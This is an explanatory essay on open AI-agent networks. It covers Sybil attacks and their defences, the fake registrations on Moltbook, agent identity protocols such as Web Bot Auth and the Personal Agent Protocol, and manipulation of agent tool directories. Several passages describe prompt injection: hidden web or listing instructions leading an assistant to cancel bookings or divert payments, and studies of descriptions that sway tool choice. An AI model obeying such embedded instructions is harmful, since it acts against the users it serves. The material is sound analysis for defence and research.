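Two of the obstacles that held back Mastodon may matter less for agents. Users may never have to choose a server, because the assistant's maker would deal with the inconvenience of an open protocol. Someone who asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon doesn't need to know whether it found one through such a protocol, and their friends don't need to use the same assistant.

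This also means users would put little pressure on anyone to keep the network open. If 98.5% of people accept the host that an app suggests, most will probably accept whatever network their assistant uses. The assistants' makers and the businesses that assistants deal with would then choose the network.

Businesses have reasons to care about decentralization that most social media users lack. Suppose a hotel group gets 20,000 bookings a year through a platform and pays $15 on each. If its own agent took half of those bookings directly, the group would save $150,000 a year, which might pay for someone to run the agent. A person who leaves X for Mastodon saves no money. Before signing a contract, large buyers often ask how they could change suppliers later, so credible exit may be easier to sell to them than to the public.

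But businesses like convenience too. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) examined a sample of 179 addresses for servers that connect agents to tools through the open protocol MCP. Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of those that responded. The concentration index was about 7,400, while email's domains score less than 1,000 on the same index. The operators can presumably move to another host, as Bluesky's users can, but so far most have had no reason to.

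Business buyers also need privacy, which the AT Protocol doesn't provide for individual records. Eberhardt and Habiba, who work at IBM, tried the protocol on a case in which an airline has to find rooms for stranded passengers at three competing hotels. They listed six things the agents would need. The protocol helped with five, including proof of who wrote each message and which version of an offer someone accepted, but it lacked control over who may read a record.

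The hotels must not see one another's prices, so each sees only its own exchange with the airline. The shared record then becomes three private conversations, and only the airline sees all of them. Eberhardt and Habiba think a shared record might still help inside the airline, for example when a new agent has to take over halfway, but they have not yet tested this.

Agents that bargain will probably need something closer to ActivityPub or email, where a message goes only to the parties it concerns. Bluesky's design suits information that businesses want everyone to see, such as opening hours or the rooms a hotel has free tonight.

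## Fake identities in a network anyone can join

In a network anyone can join, one party can pose as many independent members, which is called a Sybil attack. This matters wherever a network counts its members, for example to take a vote, hand out free trials or limit how much each visitor may use. If a shop lets each agent refresh a page once a minute, a buyer posing as 500 agents can refresh it 500 times a minute. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which sets out threats to agent networks, notes that every identity used in such an attack may be valid on its own. A shop that checks agents one at a time could therefore miss the attack.

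Fake identities also make second opinions unreliable. Suppose the assistant planning the Lisbon trip asks five randomly chosen agents whether a guesthouse exists and accepts the majority answer. The network has 1,000 honest agents, and a fraudster has added 9,000 false ones at one cent each. For $90, the fraudster controls at least three of the five answers about 99% of the time.

### Douceur's result

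Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether computers that communicate only through messages can tell how many separate parties they are dealing with. In the model, every message reaches everyone, no attacker can break the encryption, and no trusted authority issues identities. Each honest computer presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present several. Real networks are harder to defend, so a defense that fails in the model is unlikely to work outside it.

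An identity can be just a cryptographic key. Signatures show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but anyone can generate more keys, so two different keys may still belong to one party. Without an authority to verify identities, a computer can only test newcomers itself or trust the word of members it has already accepted.

To test newcomers, it can set each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Douceur proves two limits on such tests:

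- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ members. If the puzzle has to be solvable on a phone, a server with 1,001 times a phone's power can pass as 1,001 phones.
- All newcomers have to take the test at the same time. Otherwise even a phone can solve one-minute puzzles one after another and collect 1,001 identities in under 17 hours.

Vouching has similar problems. Suppose a network accepts anyone whom *q* members vouch for. An attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If the honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, the attacker can also present a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, one weak machine can obtain 1,000/10 = 100 identities this way, far more than the ten it needs to start vouching for others itself.

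Douceur concludes that without a "logically centralized authority," Sybil attacks are always possible unless members have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests. Neither condition is realistic in a large, open network. A phone has far less computing power than a data center, and newcomers arrive all the time, which makes tests hard to coordinate.

The result doesn't show that every attack is easy or worthwhile. A network may also keep working despite a limited number of fake identities. For example, if it works as long as fewer than a third of identities are dishonest, and each attacker can pass as ten members, it can tolerate roughly one attacker in thirty participants.

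Douceur points out that some systems rely on such an authority implicitly, by using internet addresses, domain names or keys built into hardware, instead of having a company issue certificates. The Agent Network Protocol's recommended identifiers, which are based on web domains, could work this way. At $10 each, 1,001 domains would cost an attacker about $10,000 a year. But the owner of one domain can create any number of subdomains for free, so the network would have to count only registered domains. Douceur also warns that unrelated changes can break this defense. For example, a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses weakened the central allocation that a storage system depended on.

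### Fees and deposits

In a network of 1,000 honest agents that decides by majority, an attacker needs 1,001 identities to win every vote. The table shows what those identities would cost under different rules for joining, assuming 5% annual interest on deposits.

| Cost of joining | The attacker pays | The 1,000 honest agents pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | About $10 | $10 |
| $5 fee | About $5,000 | $5,000 |
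| $50 fee | About $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $50 deposit, returned after a year | About $2,500 in lost interest, or the $50,000 deposit if caught | $2,500 in lost interest |

Charging a fee for each identity raises the attacker's costs, but the honest members together always pay about as much as the attacker needs to spend to win a majority. If control of a vote is worth $50,000, a fee high enough to deter the attack also costs the honest members about $50,000 in total. Fees work better in large networks because more members share that cost. With a million honest members, a five-cent fee would make a majority cost $50,000. But this only helps if the value of winning doesn't grow with the network. A fee that a bank wouldn't notice could also keep out a student who runs one agent.

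A deposit is much cheaper for honest members because they get it back. It works only if someone can detect cheating and has the power to keep the money. If nobody can show that one attacker controls the 1,001 identities, the attacker gets the deposit back too. If that judge is careless or corrupt, honest members can lose theirs.

### Links between people

Another defense uses social links, which are harder to create in bulk than accounts. SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues published in 2006, models a network as people linked by friendships. An attacker can add any number of fake people and link them to each other, but has to fool a real person to get each link to the honest part of the network. As a result, many fakes are connected to real people through only a few links.

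SybilGuard uses this bottleneck. Each member traces a path along friendships, following a fixed random rule at every step, and accepts a newcomer if their paths cross. Paths from real people usually cross, while most paths from fakes never get through the few links to honest people. The number of fakes accepted depends on how many of these links the attacker has, rather than on how many fakes the attacker creates. Its 2008 successor, SybilLimit, cut the number accepted per link by a factor of about 200 in experiments on a network of a million members.

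Both systems assume that honest people rarely link to fakes and that the honest part of the network is well connected. Neither assumption is safe. A 2011 study of Renren, a Chinese social network, found that most fake accounts had befriended real users rather than one another. A small, honest community with few outside contacts can also look like a cluster of fakes.

Agents may make links even less informative. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied who commented on whose posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents. About 86% of first contacts between agents began with one responding to the other's new post, and only about 1% of links went both ways. Such a comment is almost no evidence that one agent trusts another. A history of paid invoices between two businesses would be better evidence, but a new guesthouse wouldn't have one.

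### One credential per person

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential that lets people prove they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer checks each person, perhaps in person or against a passport, and gives them at most one credential. When the holder signs up for a website, cryptography proves that the credential is valid without showing whose it is. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, so it can tell if the same person opens a second account. Another website sees a different pseudonym, so the two can't combine their records.

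Compared with a fee, this defense puts more of the cost on attackers. If people would rent out their credentials for $20 each, an attacker would pay about $20,000 for the 1,001 needed to outvote 1,000 honest members, who would pay nothing extra. The defense depends on people being unable to get a second credential and unwilling to hand over their own. Some people would surely sell theirs, and thieves could steal others. If there were only one issuer, anyone it turned away would be shut out. Having several issuers would solve that problem, but someone could then collect a credential from each. With five issuers, an attacker who obtained all five credentials from each of just 201 people could outvote 1,000 honest members who had one each.

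*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that such proofs don't carry over to AI agents, which have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to copy. It suggests establishing uniqueness in other ways, perhaps through a statement from the agent's operator, a deposit or a "fingerprint" of the model. A fingerprint alone seems unpromising, because thousands of honest agents may run on the same model. The objection is right about counting agents, but an agent could carry its owner's credential so that the network could count owners instead. The network would still need to check that the owner had authorized the agent.

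### A central issuer

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, and the one researchers propose most often. But Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, according to the survey, this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive and slow in a large system. The issuer also has to detect and revoke lost and stolen identities.

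*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a legal owner who has passed an identity check, using a cryptographic proof to keep the owner's documents private. This makes new identities costly and gives victims someone to hold responsible. But one person can own many companies. If registering a company costs $100, 1,001 of them cost about $100,000. An attacker would have little reason to spend that much to win a forum vote, but might do so to commit a fraud worth millions.

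An identity issuer that everyone needs can control who joins the network, even if every message travels over an open protocol. This is less of a problem for openness if the issuer has no stake in who sells what. Governments already verify people's identities to issue passports, and a passport office has less reason than a shopping platform to keep out a rival's agent. But a government could exclude people for other reasons, and many people have no passport. *Toward Web 4.0* finds that no current standard for agents guarantees that a network can count them as distinct parties, so the choice of issuer is mostly theoretical for now.

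### One owner with many agents

Many people and companies will have good reasons to run more than one agent. The researcher going to Lisbon may have one assistant for work and another for home, and either assistant might start ten helper agents for a few minutes to compare flights. A hotel group may run a service agent for each of its 300 hotels. None of this is a Sybil attack as long as the agents don't pose as independent parties.

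A limit of one agent per person would forbid these uses. "One agent, one vote" would permit them, but it would give the hotel group 300 votes to the guesthouse's one. It would also reward anyone who started more agents before a vote. It makes more sense to give each owner one vote. To limit traffic, a site could cap an owner's total requests, however many agents send them, or charge for each request.

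Many transactions don't require anyone to count distinct participants. A guesthouse that takes a prepaid booking has little reason to care how many other agents the guest runs, as long as the payment is good. Much of the shopping and booking that people want from agents could therefore work on an open network where the Sybil problem is unsolved. Sybil attacks do the most harm when a decision depends on reports from many strangers.

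In those cases, a network could weigh agents by their record instead of counting them equally, but fake identities can create records for one another. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a group of five to ten colluding agents that mostly called each other. Of the four ranking methods it compared, ranking by usage alone gave the group the most weight. Methods that took competence into account did better, but the simulation could specify competence, while a real network would have to measure it. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) adds that older reputation systems assume fairly stable identities, while an agent's owner can replace its code and keep its name.

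Even agents with different, honest owners may not be independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Cui and Du in which agents debated a question. An attacker controlled a minority of the agents and had that minority argue confidently for a chosen answer, which drew the other agents toward it. So an attacker may not need 1,001 identities if the honest agents talk to each other before they vote.

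Agents from the same maker raise a related problem. Even if they belong to a thousand different people, they may all make the same mistake, and the maker could change all of their answers with one update. An assistant that needs five independent opinions would do better to ask agents that run on different models from different makers.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key in its public code that gave access to the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could use a simple script to register unlimited agents, and people could post while posing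 as agents.

The ratio of 88 to 1 is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. Gal Nagli of Wiz said his own agent had registered a million accounts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). If the 1.5 million agents included all of those, the rest averaged about 29 per owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that linking an agent to a human was optional, so many agents may have had no recorded owner. Nagli's accounts show the network's weakness better than the ratio does, since one person produced most of its apparent population.

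Most registered agents did nothing visible. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by October 6. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

A few busy accounts could dominate the site. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the data. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a shared script. Li first attributes the accounts to a single operator but later reports that their comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against a single operator. Li also reports that their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened, but the paper's dates for the surge and the drop overlap, so the timing is uncertain.

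Moltbook let owners claim their agents through an account on X. By March it had 2.8 million agents, and owners had verified just under 200,000 of them, or about 7%, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* (2026). Moltbook also introduced a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people. The puzzle may keep out someone typing by hand, but it doesn't prevent a Sybil attack, because all of an attacker's agents can solve it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people got around the site's verification to post large amounts of spam and hidden instructions aimed at other agents.

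Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook. The Decoder quotes Meta's Vishal Shah as saying that Moltbook's team had set up a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners." New terms made users responsible for what their agents do, but DigitalToday reports that signing up still required only an X account. An attacker who can open many X accounts can therefore appear as many owners.

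One company ran Moltbook from the start and could have limited registrations, so its early failure shows that a central operator protects against fake identities only if it checks who is joining. Stricter checks would make Meta's registry more useful to other services that need to tell owners apart. They would also give Meta, which makes the Muse assistant, a say over whose agents those services accept.

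## Proving who an agent acts for, and who checks the proof

A registry that links each agent to an owner, like the one Meta acquired with Moltbook, covers only one of the four claims a hotel or shop may want to check about a visiting agent.

| Claim | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which software it is | This is Muse | A name in the request, or a signature |
| Who operates it | Meta runs it | A key on the operator's web domain |
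| Whom it acts for | The researcher who booked room 12 | A sign-in at the hotel |
| What it may do | View the booking but not cancel it | A permission the researcher granted |

Suppose a thief tricks the researcher into revealing the password for a Lisbon hotel's website. The thief rents an agent from a reputable company, and the agent signs in, cancels the room and asks for the refund on a different card. The hotel can confirm that the software is genuine, that the company operates it and that the password is correct, even though the agent is acting for the thief.

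The fourth claim can fail even when the other three are true. The researcher's own assistant might obey a hidden instruction in a web page to cancel the hotel booking. The hotel would then be dealing with the right software, operator and customer, but the customer would not have authorized the cancellation.

The first claim has traditionally been the easiest to fake. Every web request can carry a line of text that names the browser or bot behind it, and any program can write "Chrome" or "ChatGPT" there. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as a Chrome browser to get around blocks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers for agents to use. Signed requests would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

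### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, replaces the line of text with a signature. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, at a standard address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the operator's software signs a few details, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time when the signature expires. It also tells the site where to find the public key.
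3. The site, or a network provider that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site or provider applies its policy. It might admit the agent, slow it down, set it a test or block it.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key recently signed a request to this site. It is good evidence for the second claim, and for the first if the operator uses a separate key for each product. It doesn't help verify the other two, so the thief's agent in the refund fraud would pass the check.

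The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core protocols, published the signature method as a standard, RFC 9421, in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group on using the method for bots and agents, starting from drafts that Cloudflare had helped write. Cloudflare and several agent companies started using Web Bot Auth without waiting for an approved standard, so they took the risk that details would change.

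Lee explains in *The age of agents* that under Cloudflare's program, the service that runs an agent's browser signs the agent's requests. The signer is often neither the user nor the company that built the agent. The program's first four members, in August 2025, were ChatGPT agent, Anchor Browser, Browserbase and Goose, an open-source agent from the company Block. A signature from Browserbase shows that a request came through Browserbase, but not which customer directed it.

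In July 2026, Cloudflare proposed a partial remedy in Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. Services would pass along the name of the operator behind each request in an existing web header, so that a site's rule about an operator would hold even if its requests came through several other companies. The site would still have to trust each of those companies to pass on the name honestly. The proposal's example names OpenAI, so the header would identify the company but not the person.

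### Cloudflare's policy and its defaults

Lee sets three conditions for a "signed agent": it generally takes its instructions from an end user, its browsing service signs requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare lists the agents it accepts in a public directory. Cloudflare's customers can write rules for those agents.

For years, Cloudflare admitted bots on its "Verified" list by default, but it ended that policy in July 2026. It still blocks unverified bots by default, and a verified bot now gets in only if the site allows its category. The three main categories are search crawlers, crawlers that collect training data, and agents acting for a person. According to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic*, every customer, including those on the free plan, can block each category on all pages, only on pages with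 ads, or not at all.

The company also announced new defaults for domains that join from September 15, 2026. They block agents and training crawlers on pages that display ads, but allow search crawlers. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. This is the same conflict between agents and advertising, but here one company sets the default for every new customer.

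The default for agents makes most sense for a news site or blog, which earns nothing when an agent reads the page for someone. It suits a small hotel less well. If the hotel shows a car rental ad beside its room list, agents may be unable to read the list, and the hotel could lose a $300 booking to protect a few cents of ad income. The owner can change the setting but first has to realize it is causing the problem.

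The default also weakens the incentive to sign. Lee and Becker want honest bots to get more access. But on a page with ads, an agent gets blocked if it identifies itself and gets in if it passes for a person. Signing also makes an operator's requests easier to block everywhere. Operators benefit from signing only if enough sites give signed agents something they refuse to unknown ones.

### Who decides which agents get in

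Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports the signatures but objects to the approval process Cloudflare has built around them. Anyone can publish a key, but an operator that wants the widely recognized badge has to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes a bot from its list if the bot becomes inactive. Nemethi calls this quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web. An agent that one person runs for a few bookings a year would presumably never qualify.

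Cloudflare replies that site owners set the policy, and this argument has considerable merit. An owner can admit agents everywhere with one setting, or leave Cloudflare. Anyone can get the public keys, so an owner can also check signatures independently or hire a Cloudflare competitor to do it. If owners had to judge every agent themselves, many would probably block them all, which would be worse for newcomers than having to fill out an application form.

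But owners choose from categories that Cloudflare defines, and Cloudflare decides which bots belong in each. Many owners will never open the settings, just as nearly all new Bluesky users accept the host that the app suggests. Lee and Becker themselves call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth." An agent without that status could fail partway through a trip that needs several sites, as a disguised agent might.

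Cloudflare also has business interests on both sides of this decision. It sells protection against bots, and it rents out a browsing service for agents that is on its own list of signed agents. Nothing suggests that it has treated rival services unfairly, and two of them were among the first four signed agents. But a rival that Cloudflare rejected would have reason to wonder whether the decision was fair. Nemethi may not be neutral either, since the site that published the criticism promotes its own verification project.

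Nemethi proposes a neutral directory and verification methods that don't depend on one company's registry. This would help new agents if large providers accepted the directory's decisions. But a provider would have little reason to accept them if the directory let in more bad bots, because customers would blame the provider. Cloudflare's list, like Gmail's filters, is useful partly because it is strict.

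### The Personal Agent Protocol

Web Bot Auth leaves the third and fourth claims open, and a newer protocol is meant to settle them. On October 6, 2026, Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy," with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, as reported in PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Poppy would replace what its website calls an "all or nothing" choice, in which either the company blocks the agent or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can.

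With the Lisbon hotel, the protocol could work like this:

1. The hotel publishes a file called poppy.json at a standard address on its domain. The file lists the ways an agent can deal with the hotel and where customers sign in.
2. The researcher's assistant reads the file and starts a session without signing in. The hotel may let any agent search for rooms at this stage.
3. To see the booking, the researcher signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses whether the assistant may view the account, make changes or both.
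4. The hotel gives the assistant a token that carries those permissions. It works until the researcher or the hotel revokes it.
5. The hotel can require the researcher's approval before the assistant books another room.

The assistant never needs the password. A thief who rented an agent would still have to get past the hotel's sign-in page, which might require a code from the researcher's phone. A hidden instruction to cancel the room would fail if the researcher had allowed the assistant only to view the booking. But the protocol relies on the hotel's sign-in, so it wouldn't stop a thief who had both the password and the code.

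Some companies may accept weaker evidence. Under the protocol, they can let agents sign in with a customer's email address and password, which brings back part of the old problem. According to Park's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), Turkish Airlines lets agents retrieve a booking with its reference number and the passenger's surname. Anyone who has seen the confirmation email could supply both.

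The protocol also protects agents from some fake businesses. The assistant checks that the sign-in server named in poppy.json lists the site's domain. Without this check, a fraudulent site could name a real hotel's sign-in server, wait for the researcher to sign in there, and collect the token. But a fraudster can still register a domain that resembles the hotel's and set up a matching sign-in server. The check would then pass, and the researcher would have to notice the wrong name.

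*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements the first draft for both agents and companies. The agent signs its messages and adds a fresh proof to every request, so a stolen token is of little use without the agent's key. For important actions, the company proposes an exact change, such as a refund of €240, and the user approves it. If the company changes the amount, it needs a new approval. According to Park, version 1.0 still lacks signed approvals, so it may be hard to prove to anyone else afterward what the user agreed to.

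### Who has joined

The protocol has spread quickly. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in its first month. Version 1.0 followed in mid-November, when Sierra announced that more than 100 companies had become design partners. Muse now looks for a poppy.json file on every site it visits, and every Shopify store publishes one automatically.

Agents can do less so far than the number of partners suggests. Park notes that Sierra counts the consumer finance company Synchrony among the businesses using the protocol, although Synchrony is still exploring what to do with it. Mercury, which offers banking services, is further along. Its customers' agents can check balances and request transfers, which then go through the account's approval rules. This goes beyond the read-only access that most banks give agents.

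On November 17, three Shopify stores and Mercury also had outdated files for version 0.4, which an agent that supports only version 1.0 can't use. This is probably temporary, since Shopify can update all its stores at once.

Amazon, Google, Apple and Anthropic were not among the launch partners. The November list has more than 100 names, but Park's caption gives only seven, which include OpenAI and Visa but none of those four. Amazon's participation would matter most to shoppers, but joining wouldn't oblige it to open its store to agents, because the protocol lets each company decide which agents to allow.

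*Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Stripe and Shopify were already on a protocol run by Visa. Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity, while the Personal Agent Protocol covers what the customer has allowed, so a shop could use both (poppy.md, *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, 2026). PACT is a closer rival to the Personal Agent Protocol. The company Decagon launched it on the same day to deal with the same problem of consent.

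Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects the money and power around the standard to go to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. Discovery is less of a concern in the protocol itself, since each company publishes its file on its own domain. But an assistant still has to choose which domains to visit, and the protocol leaves that choice to the assistant's maker.

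Neely's concern about default permissions is stronger. If a sign-in page suggests "view and make changes," most people will probably accept it, including those who only wanted to check a delivery date. Neely also asks whether an agent without certification can still reach a business. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, a business can admit such agents, but it can also admit only Muse. The protocol is free for anyone to implement, so its message format is open, but companies can still choose to keep access platform-mediated.

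### Issuers without a single center

An open network would need proofs that don't all depend on one company's list. Several methods can provide them, and each gives somebody the power to vouch for an agent and to withdraw that support.

| Method | Whom a site must trust | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Key on a web domain | The domain's owner and the companies that run the domain | The owner, who can remove the key, or the registrar, which can suspend the domain |
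| Decentralized identifier | Depends on where the identifier's keys are listed | Usually the owner, and sometimes whoever hosts the list |
| Credentials from competing issuers | Every issuer the site accepts | The issuer, for its own credentials |
| Proof that hides the name | The issuer and the design of the proof | The issuer, if the proof includes a check for revocation |

Publishing keys on domains is the simplest option, because the infrastructure exists and thousands of registrars compete to sell names. Web Bot Auth already does this. *Agent Authentication Protocol* (Shonibare, 2026) also ties the operator's identity to its domain but handles the user's delegation and consent to each task separately. That separation is sensible, since owning a domain can't show what the user wants. Domains also expire, so if a travel startup closes, a fraudster can buy its lapsed domain, publish a new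 key and inherit the startup's reputation. A site can guard against this by treating a sudden change of key as a warning.

A decentralized identifier points to a document that lists the keys for a person, company or agent. W3C standardized the format in 2022 but did not specify where the document is kept. In *Intégrer une identité vérifiable à un agent Claude Code*, kaizencode (2026) sets up separate identifiers for an owner and the owner's agent, and uses the owner's identifier to sign a mandate for the agent. The owner's private key stays on the owner's computer, so a thief who breaks into the agent gets only the agent's key, which the owner can replace.

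But both of kaizencode's documents sit on the owner's web domain, so this version relies on the same registrar and web host as an ordinary domain key. Identifiers in this "decentralized" W3C format can also depend on a single company, as Bluesky's did when the company ran the list of them itself. Another version uses the key itself as the identifier. No outside party can revoke that key, but the owner can't replace it if someone steals it.

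*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026), an unrelated design with a confusingly similar name, uses no central registry or trusted third party. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and has no endorsement from the IETF. In this design, a person signs a mandate for an agent, which can pass on part of its authority to a helper. A signed chain like this shows that the helper's authority goes back to a certain key, but without a registry, a guesthouse that has never seen the key can't tell whose it is.

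Often the guesthouse doesn't need to know who the customer is. If it saves the key used to make and prepay a booking, it can accept a later change signed with that key or authorized by a mandate signed with it. This confirms that the same customer is back without the guesthouse learning their name from any issuer. This works less well for a first booking without payment, where the guesthouse wants some assurance before it holds the room.

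For that, the researcher could show a credential from a university, a bank or a government. EU countries are due to offer residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which could supply one such credential. If a site accepts several issuers, a refusal by one wouldn't shut the researcher out, but a site that accepts any of 20 issuers is exposed to the mistakes of all of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%.

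On the web, many competing companies issue the security certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site, but a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust. In 2011, hackers broke into one issuer, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and created a false certificate for Google. The makers of the main browsers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and it went bankrupt. Most small hotels won't choose 20 issuers themselves, so Cloudflare or Shopify could end up deciding which issuers to trust for agents.

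The last method lets a person prove a fact about themselves without giving a name. Personhood credentials work this way, and a hotel could use the same cryptography to check that an agent's owner is over 18 or has a valid payment guarantee. Revocation is harder with this method, because a site can't look up a name it never sees. The agent can prove that its credential isn't on the issuer's list of revoked ones, or the issuer can make credentials that last a day and refuse to renew any that should be revoked. With daily renewal, a stolen credential might work for up to 24 hours, and an issuer that went offline for two days would lock out everyone who relies on its credentials.

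The Personal Agent Protocol offers weaker privacy. Charles explains that it gives each company a different identifier for the same user, as a personhood credential does. A hotel and an airline could still match their records by name or email address. The assistant's maker may see both sessions, and Neely warns that a party in this position could use what it learns to target advertising or help sellers charge some customers more.

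Web Bot Auth can give independent agents less privacy than commercial ones. Someone who uses ChatGPT's agent shares its signature with very many other people, while someone who runs an agent alone, with a key on a personal domain, presents the same unique signature to every site. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not work for people who need to remain anonymous. They suggest exploring private rate limiting, in which a visitor proves that it has stayed within a site's limit on requests without revealing which visitor it is. That would let a site control traffic from unknown agents without identifying them, but a bank could not use it to find out whose money an agent was about to move.

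## Spam and ranking manipulation in agent directories

A signature can show that an agent belongs to a certain guesthouse, but an assistant has to find the guesthouse before it can check the signature. An assistant that has never booked a room in Lisbon would probably start with a directory:

1. Each business registers its agent or tool and writes its own listing, with a name, a description and the details the tool needs to work.
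2. The assistant sends the directory a query, such as a guesthouse near the venue for three nights.
3. The directory searches its index, ranks the matches and returns some of them.
4. The assistant's model reads those listings and picks one, or asks several businesses for offers.
5. The assistant accepts an offer.

Someone can interfere at every step of an assistant's search for a tool or service. A spammer can register a hundred near-copies of one listing, or use fake identities to make it look popular. The directory can put whoever pays it at the top. A seller can write a listing that praises its own tool or hides an instruction to the model that reads it. A seller can reply instantly with a mediocre offer, hoping the assistant stops looking.

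Even an open directory can leave most of its entries hard to find. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, describe the Almanac, the public registry of the Agentverse platform. It had more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, but the platform's search returned at most 10,000 entries, and few assistants would read even a hundred of them.

Sellers' descriptions are weak evidence because a fraudulent guesthouse can publish the same sentence as easily as an honest one. A price is better evidence, since the seller has to honor it. The problem is worse for tools that agents reach through MCP. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) points out that the model sees a tool's name, its description and the fields it accepts, but not its code. Of the 367,174 MCP tools in the paper's data, 169 were named "send_email", and a model can't tell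 from that name which of them delivers the mail.

### What a description can change

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools that did the same thing and edited only one tool's description. They ran every test in both orders to cancel out any advantage of being listed first. Adding one sentence of self-promotion made GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the other. A combination of edits raised this to more than eleven times. Mentions of famous companies and people swayed GPT-4.1 but had almost no effect on Qwen.

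*ToolTweak* (2025) repeated the experiment and found an advantage of up to 6.5 times. As a defense, it also tested rewriting the descriptions in neutral language before the model read them. The model then used the edited tools slightly less than the originals. A directory would need to do this only once per listing, but it would also gain control over how every seller appears.

Praising a tool still made two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, more likely to choose it. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and then had the models choose between pairs of tools. Praise that made no checkable claim raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A verifiable specification raised it no more than a single superlative did.

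The praise did harm when a task depended on a numerical limit. Some of Wang's tasks exceeded what one of the tools could handle, such as an email to 120 people when the tool's limit was three. Across four such applications, praise for the inadequate tool raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%. Showing limits in separate fields, with no sales text, raised nano's rate of correct choices on these tasks from 49% to 88%. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had.

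Stronger models seem harder to sway. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added a sales claim to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. A strong claim of popularity offset a 12.9% price increase with GPT-4o, but only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. On $130 headphones, that is about $17 for GPT-4o and $2.30 for Claude Sonnet. Part of the gap may come from how sharply each model reacts to price. The test also used only six pairs of headphones and six of coffee machines.

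*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between models in a market simulated by Microsoft researchers. Restaurants and contractors in the simulation advertised fake awards, invented satisfied customers, spread false warnings about rivals and hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. However, the researchers wrote these attacks in advance, while a real seller could keep changing a description until sales rose.

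Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested a mild form of manipulation in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They showed an AI model a product's rivals and their market shares, then had it rewrite the product's description once without inventing features. The rewrites raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three-quarters of them had no significant effect, but the best one raised it by 23.6 points.

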